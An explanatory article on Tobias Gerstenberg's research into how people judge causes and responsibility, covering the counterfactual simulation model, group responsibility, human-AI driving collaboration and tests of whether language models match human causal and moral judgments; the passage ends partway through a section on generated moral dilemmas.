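# Tobias Gerstenberg on causal and moral judgment and AI alignment

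## How people judge causes: the counterfactual simulation model

Tobias Gerstenberg is a cognitive psychologist who leads the Causality in Cognition Lab at Stanford University. He studies how people decide what caused an event and whom to hold responsible for it. His main theoretical contribution is the counterfactual simulation model (CSM), according to which people judge causes by simulating what would have happened otherwise. With Noah Goodman, Jan-Philipp Fränken and others, he has also tested whether language models make causal and moral judgments as people do, and has developed methods for training AI assistants to follow people's wishes.

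Gerstenberg earned his master's degree and doctorate at University College London under David Lagnado, then was a postdoctoral associate in Joshua Tenenbaum's lab at MIT, according to his Stanford HAI profile. MIT News reported in October 2017 that he would join Stanford's psychology department in 2018. He wrote the main papers behind the counterfactual simulation model with Lagnado, Tenenbaum and Goodman.

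### Intuitive theories as programs

A causal judgment is a person's view of how much one thing caused a particular outcome, such as "This stone broke the window." It differs from a general rule like "Stones break windows," because someone can be sure of the rule and still be unsure whether this stone broke the window.

Philosophers disagree about what makes such a judgment true. Process theorists look for a physical connection, such as force passing from the stone to the window. Dependence theorists ask whether the window would have broken without the throw. The two tests usually agree, but they give different answers when two people throw stones that hit a bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it. Both throws transfer force to the bottle, but it would have broken with only one of them. Gerstenberg starts from the dependence theorists' question and answers it with a detailed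 simulation of the process.

To judge what would have happened, people need some working knowledge of how the world works. Psychologists call this knowledge an intuitive theory, such as intuitive physics for objects or intuitive psychology for people. Gerstenberg and his collaborators treat an intuitive theory as a generative model, a representation of how events in a domain come about that a person can run to produce possible outcomes. They write these models as probabilistic programs, which are computer code with random steps, so repeated runs can produce different outcomes. For physics, the program resembles a video game engine. It stores objects with properties such as mass and friction and moves them by roughly Newtonian rules.

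For human action, the program describes planning. People generally choose the actions that they expect to get them what they want, given what they believe. An observer can run this backwards, a method that researchers call inverse planning. Suppose a man on his way to work stops, turns round and walks home. Which goals and beliefs would make that sensible? A forgotten wallet would. In symbols, by Bayes' rule:

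P(goals, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | goals, beliefs) × P(goals, beliefs)

The counterfactual simulation model (CSM) was first applied to causal judgments about billiard balls. Gerstenberg later combined it with inverse planning to model how people assign responsibility for helping and hindering.

### Taking the ball away

The standard test is a short animation that shows a table from above. Balls A and B enter from the right, A hits B, and B rolls through a gate in the left-hand wall. Did A cause B to go through? Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, sets out how people reach an answer, and the CSM turns it into a calculation:

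1. Record what happened: A hit B, B went through the gate, and no other ball was there.
2. Take ball A out of the scene and leave everything else alone.
3. Let B roll on from the moment at which A would have struck it. Nudge its direction at random as it goes, because an observer cannot be sure of its path.
4. Note whether B goes through the gate or misses.
5. Repeat many times, and count the share of runs in which the outcome differs from the real one.

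If B misses in three runs out of four, the CSM is 75% certain that A caused B to go through. Each run is a counterfactual, a way things could have gone but did not. Formally, the probability that A was a whether-cause of outcome e, something without which e would not have occurred, is

P_W(A → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

Here S is the full record of the actual scene and e′ is the outcome after the removal. The size of the random nudges is a free parameter that the researchers fit to people's answers.

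In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) first tested the idea on 18 clips with two groups of 41 people. One group rated whether B would have gone through the gate without A. The other rated how much A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The two groups' average ratings for each clip correlated at r = .96. When the first group was unsure what would have happened, the second group gave middling causal ratings.

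This is a very close match, but the clips also differed in what actually happened, so a sophisticated enough theory of collisions without counterfactuals might have produced the same numbers.

### Same collision, different verdict

The psychologist Phillip Wolff had already published such a theory, the force dynamics model, in 2007. In this model, the right causal word depends only on how the actual forces combine. For example, fans at the side of a pool might blow a toy boat into a buoy. If the boat was heading elsewhere and the fans changed its course, they "caused" it to hit the buoy. If it was already heading for the buoy and the fans blew from behind, they "enabled" it to hit the buoy.

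Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore built pairs of clips with identical collisions. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. A brick would have blocked B anyway in the first clip, but it is out of the way in the second. People judged that A prevented B from going through in the second clip but not in the first. Moving the brick also changes how the scene looks, so other pairs used a teleport that would have carried B to the gate if A had not interfered. In these pairs, every object stays in the same place and only the teleport's on-off marker changes, but people's judgments still differed between the clips. The same happened when B went in and people judged whether A had caused it.

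Because the force vectors are the same within each pair, the force dynamics model predicts the same judgment for both clips, but people judge them differently. Wolff and colleagues added "virtual forces" to the model in 2010, mainly to handle absences and more complicated interactions. They still held that simple causal relations need no counterfactuals, and one ball hitting another, as in these clips, is a very simple causal relation.

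All 82 participants in this experiment gave both causal and counterfactual ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated at .99 among participants who answered the counterfactual questions first and saw each clip replayed without ball A, and at .92 among those who gave causal ratings first. The first group's procedure probably strengthened the link a little, but it did not create the link, since the second group gave its causal ratings before anyone had mentioned counterfactuals.

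People might still reach these answers by some shortcut, without simulating anything. To check, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 30 people in *Eye-tracking causality*, with ten people answering each of three questions. One group judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome, another judged what would have happened without A, and the last judged only how close B had come to the middle of the gate. Eye movements that landed near the path B would have taken without A made up 23% of the total in the causal group and 22% in the counterfactual group, but 6% in the group that judged only the outcome. People also looked along this imaginary path more often when it would have ended close to the edge of the gate, where a simulation is most useful.

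Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they counted looks before the collision, when nothing had yet happened that could have gone otherwise. Strictly, people were making a hypothetical prediction about where B would go if A were not there. The researchers reply that people were gathering information they would need later to answer the causal question.

In *What would have happened?*, Gerstenberg (2022) tested whether causal judgments depend on hypothetical judgments, made beforehand about what would happen, or counterfactual judgments, made afterwards about what would have happened. The two could differ because a block in front of the gate sometimes moved during the clip. Causal judgments closely followed the counterfactual judgments, and the hypothetical judgments did not predict them. The eye movements show that people trace the path the ball would have taken, and this experiment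 shows that their causal judgments depend on what they know by the end of the clip.

### Whether it happened and how it happened

Imagining a candidate cause removed is a sufficient test when there is only one candidate, but it can give odd results when there are two. In a causal chain, a first ball hits a resting middle ball, which knocks the target ball through the gate. Without the middle ball, the first ball would have knocked the target through anyway, so the middle ball is not a whether-cause. People still rate it fairly high as a cause.

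Double prevention produces the opposite mismatch. The target ball rolls towards the gate untouched, while off to the side one ball knocks away another that was about to block the target. The target would have missed the gate without the ball that cleared its path, so that ball is a whether-cause, yet its average causal rating is low.

Gerstenberg solves this problem with a second counterfactual test, which shifts the candidate's starting position very slightly instead of removing the candidate. If the outcome changes in any detail, including exactly when and where the target crosses the line, the candidate is a how-cause. The middle ball in the chain passes this test, but the clearing ball doesn't. In practice the test identifies objects that passed force to the target, directly or through other objects, so it captures in counterfactual terms what process theorists care about.

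Gerstenberg and colleagues added one more test for the case of the two stones and the bottle. A candidate is a sufficient-cause if it would have been a whether-cause with all its rivals gone. The tests come out as follows in the main scenes:

| Scene | Candidate | Whether-cause | How-cause | Sufficient-cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | First ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Causal chain | Middle ball | no | yes | no |
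| Double prevention | Clearing ball | yes | no | no |
| Two balls hit the target together, both needed | Either ball | yes | yes | no |
| Two balls hit the target together, one would do | Either ball | no | yes | yes |
| Pre-emption | Ball that arrives first | no | yes | yes |
| Pre-emption | Ball that arrives too late | no | no | no |

For any object that made some difference to the outcome, the predicted rating is a weighted sum. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fitted weights came to roughly

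rating = 11 + 29 × whether + 25 × how + 32 × sufficient

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The researchers fit these weights to 41 people's ratings of 32 clips with three balls each. Whether-causation alone correlated with the average ratings at .61. Adding how-causation raised this to .82, and sufficiency to .87. A rival model with ten features of what actually happened, such as speed, contact and transfer of force, reached .77 with more parameters to adjust. The CSM wins, though by less than in the paired clips, and much of the rival's success came from transfer of force, which in these clips coincides with how-causation.

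Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Some cared mostly about how the outcome came about, and others about whether it would have happened without the cause and whether the cause was enough to produce it. In double prevention, one group rated the clearing ball near zero and the other rated it highly. Gerstenberg and colleagues speculate that the two groups read the question differently, with one taking it to mean "going through the way it did" and the other "going through at all".

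### "Caused", "enabled" and "affected"

English has separate words for some of these differences. Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, define three of them by combining the tests:

- A *affected* the outcome if it was a whether-cause, a how-cause or a sufficient-cause.
- A *enabled* it if it was a whether-cause or a sufficient-cause.
- A *caused* it if it was a how-cause and also either a whether-cause or a sufficient-cause. The word fits better if A was moving at the start and was the only candidate to touch the target.

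The definitions are nested, so whatever caused an outcome also enabled and affected it. Earlier psychological theories, including force dynamics, treated "caused" and "enabled" as mutually exclusive. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that people rated sentences of the form "it enabled the change, in fact it caused it" as quite acceptable, at 5.3 on average on a seven-point scale.

When "caused", "enabled" and "affected" are all true of a collision, nearly everyone says "caused". Beller and Gerstenberg propose that speakers choose the word that best helps a listener pick out the right scene. For example, if "caused" is true of one scene out of four, "enabled" of two and "affected" of three, a literal-minded listener who hears "caused" always picks the right scene. The chance falls to a half with "enabled" and a third with "affected". A speaker who chooses words in proportion to these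 chances says "caused" about 55% of the time, "enabled" 27% and "affected" 18%. Further rounds of the same reasoning and a stronger preference for the best word both make the speaker more likely to say "caused".

In a test with 62 people and 30 clips, the full model's predictions correlated with people's choices at .90. Without the reasoning about listeners, the correlation fell to .75. Responses to one clip contradicted Wolff's force dynamics theory. In that clip, B is already rolling towards the gate when A comes up behind and speeds it along. Wolff's theory clearly classes this as "enabled", like the boat with the wind behind it, but people most often chose "made no difference".

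Listeners can draw on the same reasoning. Someone who hears only that A "enabled" B to go through tends to infer that A did not cause it, and imagines A clearing an obstacle rather than striking B. Beller and Gerstenberg also showed people a speaker's sentence and asked which of two videos the speaker had seen. Their full model again fit the answers better than versions with parts removed.

### Absences and expectations

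People also cite things that never happened as causes, as when they say that B went through the gate because A didn't hit it. Process theorists find such cases awkward, since an absent collision transfers no force. Gerstenberg's CSM handles them by reversing its usual procedure, so that the observer imagines A hitting B and works out where B would have gone. If the hit would probably have kept B out, the observer judges that B went through because A didn't hit it. The imagined change is less clear-cut than removing a ball from the table, because one ball can hit another in many different ways.

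People's causal judgments also depend on what they expect. They tend to pick out the abnormal condition as the cause, so they blame a forest fire on the match and not on the oxygen, although the fire needed both. "Abnormal" covers both what rarely happens and what breaks a rule. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the CSM has no term for this. Their experiments avoided the issue because the candidate balls were equally likely to cause the outcome, prevent it or do nothing, and the researchers told participants which balls to judge. Most of the evidence on norms comes from vignettes (short written stories), but Gerstenberg and colleagues cite work by Gerstenberg with Thomas Icard, and by Lara Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, as a sign that expectations may also affect judgments about colliding balls.

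If speakers favour abnormal causes, listeners can learn what is normal from their explanations. Someone who hears that a laboratory fire started "because there was oxygen in the chamber" can reasonably guess, without being told, that the chamber was supposed to be oxygen-free.

### Where the model falls short

Gerstenberg concedes that pre-emption is a problem for the model. In these cases, one ball knocks the target through the gate a moment before a second ball would have done the same. Almost everyone gives the first ball a rating close to the maximum and the second ball zero. But the first ball was not a whether-cause, since the target would have gone in regardless, so with the weights above the model predicts a rating of about 75. The model's prediction for the second ball does match people's ratings, because that ball fails every test.

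Gerstenberg and colleagues consider several repairs. The weights might change from scene to scene, but that would require an explanation of when and why. Or people might leave out of their mental picture anything that made no difference to what happened. Leaving out the late ball would make the early one a whether-cause, but people would also leave out the brick, and the paired clips show that they keep track of it. Finally, people might leave out unused rival causes but keep unused obstacles. This fits both results, but so far it is a rule made to fit them.

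Beller and Gerstenberg explain people's choice of words better than their ratings. Their definition of "caused" accepts sufficiency in place of whether-causation, so it covers the early ball, and most people do choose "caused" for it. To exclude the late ball, they had to require that the events in the imagined scene match events that really took place. Direct contact may also influence which word people choose. In another clip, ball A opens a door by hitting a button just before a second ball would have hit it. "Enabled" was the most common answer, but about a fifth of participants said that A made no difference, which almost nobody said when A struck the target directly.

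The experiments are strong evidence that people need counterfactuals to judge causes, but weaker evidence that the CSM uses the right ones. The scenes tested have only a handful of objects, last a few seconds and hide nothing from the viewer. The CSM also doesn't explain how people learned the physics it assumes they know. Gerstenberg accepts that the scenes are simple, but he doesn't think the complexity of real life makes the approach unworkable. He suggests that when people can't simulate the details, they may be able to simulate events at a more abstract level. He lists how they choose that level as an open question.

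Scenes with people in them raise a further difficulty, because there is no single obvious alternative to imagine. With a ball, the obvious choice is to remove it, but one could imagine a person absent, present with a different intention, or replaced by somebody else. Courts use more than one of these comparisons when they ask both what would have happened but for the defendant's act and what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place.

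## How people assign responsibility to each other and to AI

Removing one person from a group often doesn't change the outcome. If 11 people all vote for the same candidate, the candidate would still have won if any one of them hadn't voted, so no single voter is a whether-cause of the victory. But the candidate won only because of their votes, so it would be odd to conclude that nobody was responsible.

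### Sharing responsibility in a group

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, dealt with this by asking how close each person came to being decisive. They define a person's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the fewest changes to the rest of the situation that would make the person's act decisive. In a 6–5 vote, each majority voter is already decisive, so k = 0 and each gets 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so k = 5 and each voter gets 1/6. Anyone who voted for the loser gets 0.

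This measure doesn't account for what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to bear. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, though they agree that intentions matter for moral judgment.

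The measure also counts every change equally, whatever its size. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes evenly, that one change makes the second voter's vote decisive, so the measure assigns the second voter a responsibility of 1/2.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, tested the measure with a game. Each participant joined three computer players in a team that counted triangles in complicated diagrams, then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss. The study's poster lists the rules for winning, which differed between groups of participants. In one group, a team won if its four players' errors added up to six or less. In another, it won if its best player was off by no more than two, and in the last, only if all four players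 were exactly right.

Suppose the players are off by 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the last rule they lose, and the player who was off by 1 gets a responsibility of 1/3, because two others would have had to count correctly for that error to matter. Under the best-player rule they win, and the player who was off by 3 gets no credit. Participants' ratings changed with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the rival models.

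People also care about more than how close a contribution came to being decisive. In *Attributing Responsibility*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) pointed out that people sometimes hold someone responsible even when that person's contribution made no relevant difference. In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado had people judge teams of darts players, and the ratings depended on each player's skill as well as on how well the player had thrown.

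People form expectations based on a person's skill, and they learn something about the person when those expectations are defied. Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) built this idea into a model of responsibility judgments in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*. In their experiments, a small committee of Democrats and Republicans votes on a policy that one party supports. The model predicts each member's vote from the member's party and the other votes, and measures surprise as the gap between the predicted vote and the actual one. It combines surprise with the importance of the vote, which depends on Chockler and Halpern's measure and on how many people voted the same way.

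The number of voters matters because a lone yes vote can be decisive when one is enough, and so can each of five yes votes when all five are needed. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1 in both cases, but participants rated the lone vote 22 points more important on a 100-point scale. (The lone voter had also crossed party lines, which may have contributed.)

In a larger test with 208 people and 170 committee votes, the full model's predictions correlated with responsibility ratings at .77. The correlation was .76 without surprise and .29 with surprise alone. Including surprise did improve predictions of individual answers, but in this setting people mainly cared about what the vote had done.

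Langenhoff and colleagues expected character to matter more when the stakes were moral. They compared a vote to change the font of government documents with a vote to bring back corporal punishment in schools. How close a vote was to being decisive affected judgments of responsibility much less for corporal punishment than for the font, and had no detectable effect on how morally wrong people thought the vote was. A follow-up with 50 people only partly supported the prediction. How surprising a vote was counted slightly more for bad policies, but its importance to the outcome counted no less. Ratings of wrongfulness were again almost unrelated to importance. People seem to hold a voter less responsible when everyone else voted the same way, without judging the vote any less wrong.

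### Helping, hindering and pretending to help

*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) presents a model that combines inverse planning, which infers a person's intentions, with a comparison to what would have happened without that person. For example, a child who wants to help with the shopping may only slow a parent down. Inverse planning can recover the child's good intention, but judging whether the child helped also requires working out how the trip would have gone without the child.

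Their scenes show a grid with two agents, called red and blue. Red has to reach a star before time runs out. Blue can move boxes, which red can't, and uses this ability either to clear red's way or to block it. The model works out blue's responsibility as follows:

1. Infer blue's intention. The model represents blue's goal as a number, which is positive if blue gains when red does well and negative if blue gains when red does badly. It updates its estimate of this number after each of blue's moves.
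2. Take blue out of the grid and estimate how likely red's result was to change, using repeated simulations as with the billiard balls. In each run, red follows its real path for a while and then plans its own way to the star.
3. Add the two results together:

responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

In Experiment 1, 200 people watched 30 scenes. Separate groups of 50 rated blue's intention, blue's effort, red's chances without blue, and blue's responsibility. Wu and colleagues used the average intention and counterfactual ratings to predict the responsibility ratings. The best-fitting weights were 0.69 for intention and 0.25 for the counterfactual. The predictions correlated with average responsibility ratings at .93, and this version of the model fitted 30 of the 50 individuals best. With these weights, the predicted responsibility rating for a helper who scores 90 out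 of 100 for intention is about 87 if red almost certainly needed the help (a counterfactual score of 90) and about 67 if red almost certainly didn't (a score of 10).

The full model, which combines intention and counterfactual ratings, reached .93, compared with .90 for intention alone and .68 for the counterfactual alone. Replacing intention with effort lowered the full model's fit to .74, which makes sense because blue can work just as hard to block red as to help. Since the predictors were other people's ratings, the .93 supports the way the model combines intention and counterfactual but doesn't test the simulations. In separate tests, the simulations matched people's counterfactual ratings at .97 and their intention ratings at .93.

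In Experiment 2, red now tries to guess what blue wants, and blue can exploit this by pretending to help. In one scene, blue picks up a box as if to clear the path, then leaves it where it was, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. The combined model still fitted the average ratings well, at .92, but the weights changed to 0.38 for intention and 0.55 for the counterfactual. It was the best model for only 14 of 50 people. Intention alone or the counterfactual alone better described the others.

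The two experiments used different scenes, and weights like these depend on how much each rating varies from scene to scene, so the results don't establish that people care more about consequences when agents can deceive. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about both questions in Experiment 2, and so differed more in which one they relied on. Consistent with this, ratings moved closer to the middle of the scale, especially for the counterfactual.

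Experiment 3 examined the responsibility of red, the agent that blue helped or hindered. A hundred people judged an encounter in which red failed, and half of them had seen an earlier encounter between the same two agents. In some trials blue blocked red in the same way both times. In others blue helped both times, and red succeeded the first time but ignored the help the second time. Participants who had seen the earlier encounter rated red's responsibility at 73 on average, compared with 44 among those who hadn't. In the regression estimates, seeing the earlier encounter raised red's responsibility by about 41 points when blue had hindered red twice and 17 points when red had ignored help. It also lowered blue's responsibility for hindering red by an estimated 22 points or so.

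To model red's responsibility, Wu and colleagues asked whether red would have succeeded if it had learned the right lesson from the first encounter, rather than what would have happened without blue. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings of red at .79. They connect the result to victim blaming, in which people dwell on what the victim could have done differently. The procedure may have exaggerated the effect, because only the participants who saw both encounters had to say, before watching the second, whether red should do the same thing again or try something different.

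### When the partner is an AI

People hold AI systems partly responsible even when they regard them as tools. In 2023, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy ran two online studies, with 746 and 194 participants, about drivers who receive advice from an AI assistant. The advice came as spoken instructions or as signals such as a vibrating steering wheel, and in some stories a wiring fault had switched the assistant off (PsyPost, 2023). Participants assigned some responsibility to the AI assistant but none to an instrument without AI, according to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*.

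These studies show that people assign responsibility to AI, but not how they decide how much to assign. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied this question in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (2024), using a fictional commuter, Jane, who shares a car with an AI driver. They must cross an 8-by-8 grid of streets to reach Jane's workplace on time. Jane knows which roads are closed and where traffic can build up, but not whether it has. The AI has information about where traffic is bad, but not about the closures. Neither has information about an accident until the car is next to it.

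One of them starts driving. At some point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and she decides. The model assumes that she imagines both options, given what she knows, and tends to choose the one more likely to get her there on time. It then predicts her responsibility for arriving late from two quantities:

- **Expectancy:** how likely Jane was to make the other choice, given what she knew. This is high when the other choice looked better at the time.
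- **Counterfactual success:** how likely the car was to arrive on time if she had made the other choice.

The model includes each quantity and their product. For the AI, the model uses the chance that Jane would have arrived on time without help, plus a share of the responsibility left over after judging Jane.

Fifty people watched 16 failed commutes and rated how responsible Jane and the AI each were. The commutes formed eight pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same decision, but a traffic spot on the route not taken was congested in one version and clear in the other, so her other choice would have succeeded in only one of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues mirrored one grid in each pair so that participants wouldn't notice the resemblance.

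If people judge Jane by what would have happened, they should hold her more responsible when the other route was clear. On average they did, but only by 6.48 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 13.78, so the data are compatible with no effect. The effect may be larger when Jane's decision was bad given what she knew, but the evidence for this was even weaker.

The full model still predicted average ratings of Jane's responsibility fairly well, with a correlation of .83, compared with .38 for a simple model based on how long she had driven. The table compares the models by how well they predict answers that were not used to fit them. A smaller shortfall means better predictions.

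| What the model uses | Shortfall from the best model | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy, success and their product | 0 | 3 |
| Expectancy and success | 2.4 | 7 |
| Expectancy only | 5.0 | 11 |
| Product of expectancy and success only | 27.5 | 5 |
| Time in control | 46.3 | 21 |
| Success only | 54.8 | 3 |

Expectancy alone predicts almost as well as the full model, and the difference is within the margin of error. Counterfactual success alone predicts worst. Participants seem to have mostly considered whether Jane made a sensible choice with the information she had, and given less thought to whether the other choice would have worked. The last column is also a problem for the model, because time in control was the best predictor for more individuals than any other version.

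For the AI, time in control was also the best predictor of average ratings, at .96 against .64 for the counterfactual model, but those ratings barely changed from one commute to the next, so there was little variation to explain. People may judge humans by their choices and machines by their contribution, but the experiment can't establish this, mainly because Jane always made the final decision about who would drive and the AI never did. Participants might have judged Jane the same way if her partner had been a human chauffeur. Testing whether people apply a different standard to AI would require a version with two humans, or one in which the AI decides. The experiment also can't show how people share credit, because every commute failed.

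Other research suggests that time in control can't be the whole explanation. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, studied accidents in fully driverless vehicles, whose occupants never drive. They found that people hold occupants responsible because they expect them to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car. This reasoning is closer to how participants judged Jane.

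*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) extends the question from driving to cases in which people misuse an AI system or the system itself goes wrong. In some of its examples, which involve minors, parents and government authorities might also have prevented the harm. Several of these parties could be whether-causes at once, so a court needs a further reason to single one out.

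### Letting an AI simulate the alternatives

Participants in the driving study had to work out the other journey in their heads. Gerstenberg, Lara Kirfel, the legal scholar Robert MacCoun and the philosopher Thomas Icard have considered what would happen if an AI system could do this for a real accident and show the result to a jury. They call such a system a counterfactual world simulation model. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues first described it in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models* (2023), when no single system could do everything they had in mind. *When AI meets counterfactuals* (2025) is the latest version of the proposal.

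If a car hit a pedestrian, the system would use camera footage, sound recordings and witness statements to build a moving 3D reconstruction of the accident, which might show that the car was travelling at 40 mph. A lawyer could then ask what would have happened if the car had been travelling at 25 mph, or if the pedestrian had looked towards it.

The main benefit would be precision, because courts usually leave the details vague when they compare a driver with a slower driver or a reasonable person. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that a system could simulate a range of reasonable behaviour and show where the defendant's conduct falls within it.

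They also propose ways to check the reconstruction. For example, the system could reconstruct the accident without one camera's footage and then try to reproduce that footage. Passing this test shows that the system can recover the car's speed. But there is no footage of what would have happened at 25 mph, so its account of what the pedestrian would have done still depends on its assumptions about people. Gan (2025), in *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?*, raises a more basic objection. When people say "if the car had slowed down", they normally assume that everything unrelated stays as it really was, even the colour of snow, whereas a simulation contains only what its designers put into it.

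Realistic video could hide this uncertainty. Kirfel and colleagues worry that jurors will believe a simulation because they can see it, and that repeated viewings of a harmful event may dull their reactions to it. They also worry about stereotypes. If the real pedestrian was a teenager looking at a phone, the system might make the simulated teenager careless in other ways too. They recommend using featureless figures in the counterfactual scenes and labeling each simulation with how likely it is.

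The hardest problem is who chooses the counterfactual. Even "if the driver hadn't been speeding" leaves open how fast the car should go and when it should slow down. Kirfel and colleagues suggest making the smallest change that fits the question, such as lowering the speed only to the legal limit. If there is no clear limit, the system could use normal behaviour, but what people usually do can conflict with what they ought to do, as on a road where most drivers speed.

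The choice of whose behaviour to change matters even more. A defence lawyer could show the jury many simulations in which the pedestrian avoids the car and none in which the driver brakes. Experiment 3 by Wu and colleagues suggests that this could work, since people blamed red more once they had reason to think it should have acted differently. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg model responsibility by replacing a person with someone else who might have been in the same position, and a lawyer could ask for that simulation too.

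Kirfel and colleagues would exclude alternatives that demand too much of people, such as one in which a pedestrian predicts exactly how a speeding car will move. They would require special justification for extreme manoeuvres, like swerving across a double yellow line to avoid someone. They also want both sides to have equal access to the system and the right to rerun each other's simulations with different assumptions. This would make it harder for one side to hide a convenient choice, but the judge or jury would still have to decide which comparison is fair.

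## Testing whether language models judge as people do

In the driving study, Gerstenberg and his colleagues examined how people judge an AI. They have also tested whether a language model gives the same answer as a person who reads the same story.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on too, against the rules, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes, even though Suzy's weight was also needed. A researcher can change one detail, so that Billy has permission, and measure how far the share of yes answers falls. Giving both versions to a language model shows whether that detail changes its answers too, and by how much.

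A model's answers can match people's on every story in a test and still have a different basis. Suppose people's answers depend on whether Billy broke a rule against riding in pairs, while a model's depend on whether he did something unusual. Both will name Billy as the cause if children normally obey the rule, and neither will if he has permission and children often ride in pairs. Their answers will differ if children ignore the rule every day, or if Billy has permission but children rarely ride in pairs. A test that included neither of these last two versions would give the model a perfect score.

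### Stories from psychology experiments

Nie and colleagues collected 206 stories from 24 papers. For 144 of them, the question is whether something caused an outcome, and for the other 62, it is whether an action was morally permissible. Experts labelled the factors present in each story, and 25 people answered each story's question with yes or no. A story counted as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of them answered yes, so the answer that matched people's judgments could be "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

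GPT-4 did best, agreeing with people on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. The much older GPT-2 agreed on 34% and 27%. These scores are low. People were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%, higher than GPT-4's score. GPT-4 did better on the moral stories where people had a clear view. Given one story that people found permissible and one that they didn't, it ranked them in the right order about 74% of the time.

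To see what lay behind the totals, Nie and colleagues calculated the effect of each factor:

effect = average share of yes answers with the factor − average share with its opposite

For example, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. The first two rows of the table concern causal stories, and the rest concern moral stories, where "yes" means the action was permissible.

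| Factor | People say yes more often when | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | the event was abnormal | text-davinci-003 leaned further this way than people; smaller models didn't |
| Kind of norm | the event broke a rule, not just a habit | GPT-4 and Claude leaned the same way; text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned the other way |
| Avoidability | the harm would have happened anyway | ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 leaned this way much more than other models |
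| Personal force | the protagonist used no bodily force | only ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned this way |
| Role of the harm | the harm was a side effect, not a means | no model leaned clearly either way |
| Who benefits | the protagonist's own life was also at stake | text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 is a real example of the merry-go-round problem. It agreed with people on 41% of the causal stories, almost as many as GPT-4 did, but it gave more weight to broken habits than to broken rules. Small differences may not mean much, because the effects are averages over stories that also differ in other ways, and the moral stories came from only four papers.

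When larger models disagreed with people, it was rarely because they had misread the story. For each model, Nie and colleagues checked its explanations for 20 stories on which it had disagreed with people. The small text-curie-001 got the facts wrong in 11 explanations, and GPT-4 in none.

The wording of the prompt matters more. When the researchers told a GPT-3.5 model to answer as a particular person, such as a liberal activist, its agreement on the moral stories ranged from 19% to 37% depending on the person. An automatic search for better prompts found "James is a consequentialist", which raised the same model's score from 32% to 40%. Causal judgments changed much less, so moral scores in particular might not hold under a different prompt.

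### Tests written by a language model

Published stories are limited in number, and a model may have seen them in training. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write new stories following a fixed plan. Their benchmark, BigToM, tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

The researchers started with a causal template in which what people see shapes what they believe, and their beliefs and desires lead them to act. GPT-4 wrote a sentence for each part of the template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers assembled the sentences into versions in which Noor sees the swap or misses it. With 200 filled-in templates and 25 versions of each, they had 5,000 test items.

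A model got credit for a version in which Noor misses the swap only if it also answered correctly when she sees it. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 97% on what Noor believes and 79% on what she will do, but only 40% on inferring her belief from what she does, which is a form of inverse planning. People find this hard too. They were right 82% of the time when the character knew about the change and 72% when she didn't, compared with 86% and 53% for GPT-4. Most other models did worse than chance.

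GPT-4 was the best model on a test it had written itself, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing down what happens in a story is easier than inferring what someone in it believes, and GPT-4's mistakes support this. They also had Claude 2 write a set of items, on which GPT-4 scored about as well as on its own and outscored Claude 2.

This answers the worry that models favour their own items, but a model can also write bad ones. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) found this when they used the same method for moral dilemmas in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. When GPT-4 wrote both versions of a story together, it often confused harm as a means with harm as a side effect, so the researchers had to generate the two versions separately and supervise that stage.

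Each of the 50 scenarios has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or inevitable, and whether the protagonist acts or fails to stop someone else. In one scenario, Noor is an architect who can renovate a park, which would close it to residents for a while. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if she does nothing, while in the inevitable version, the city will close it anyway.

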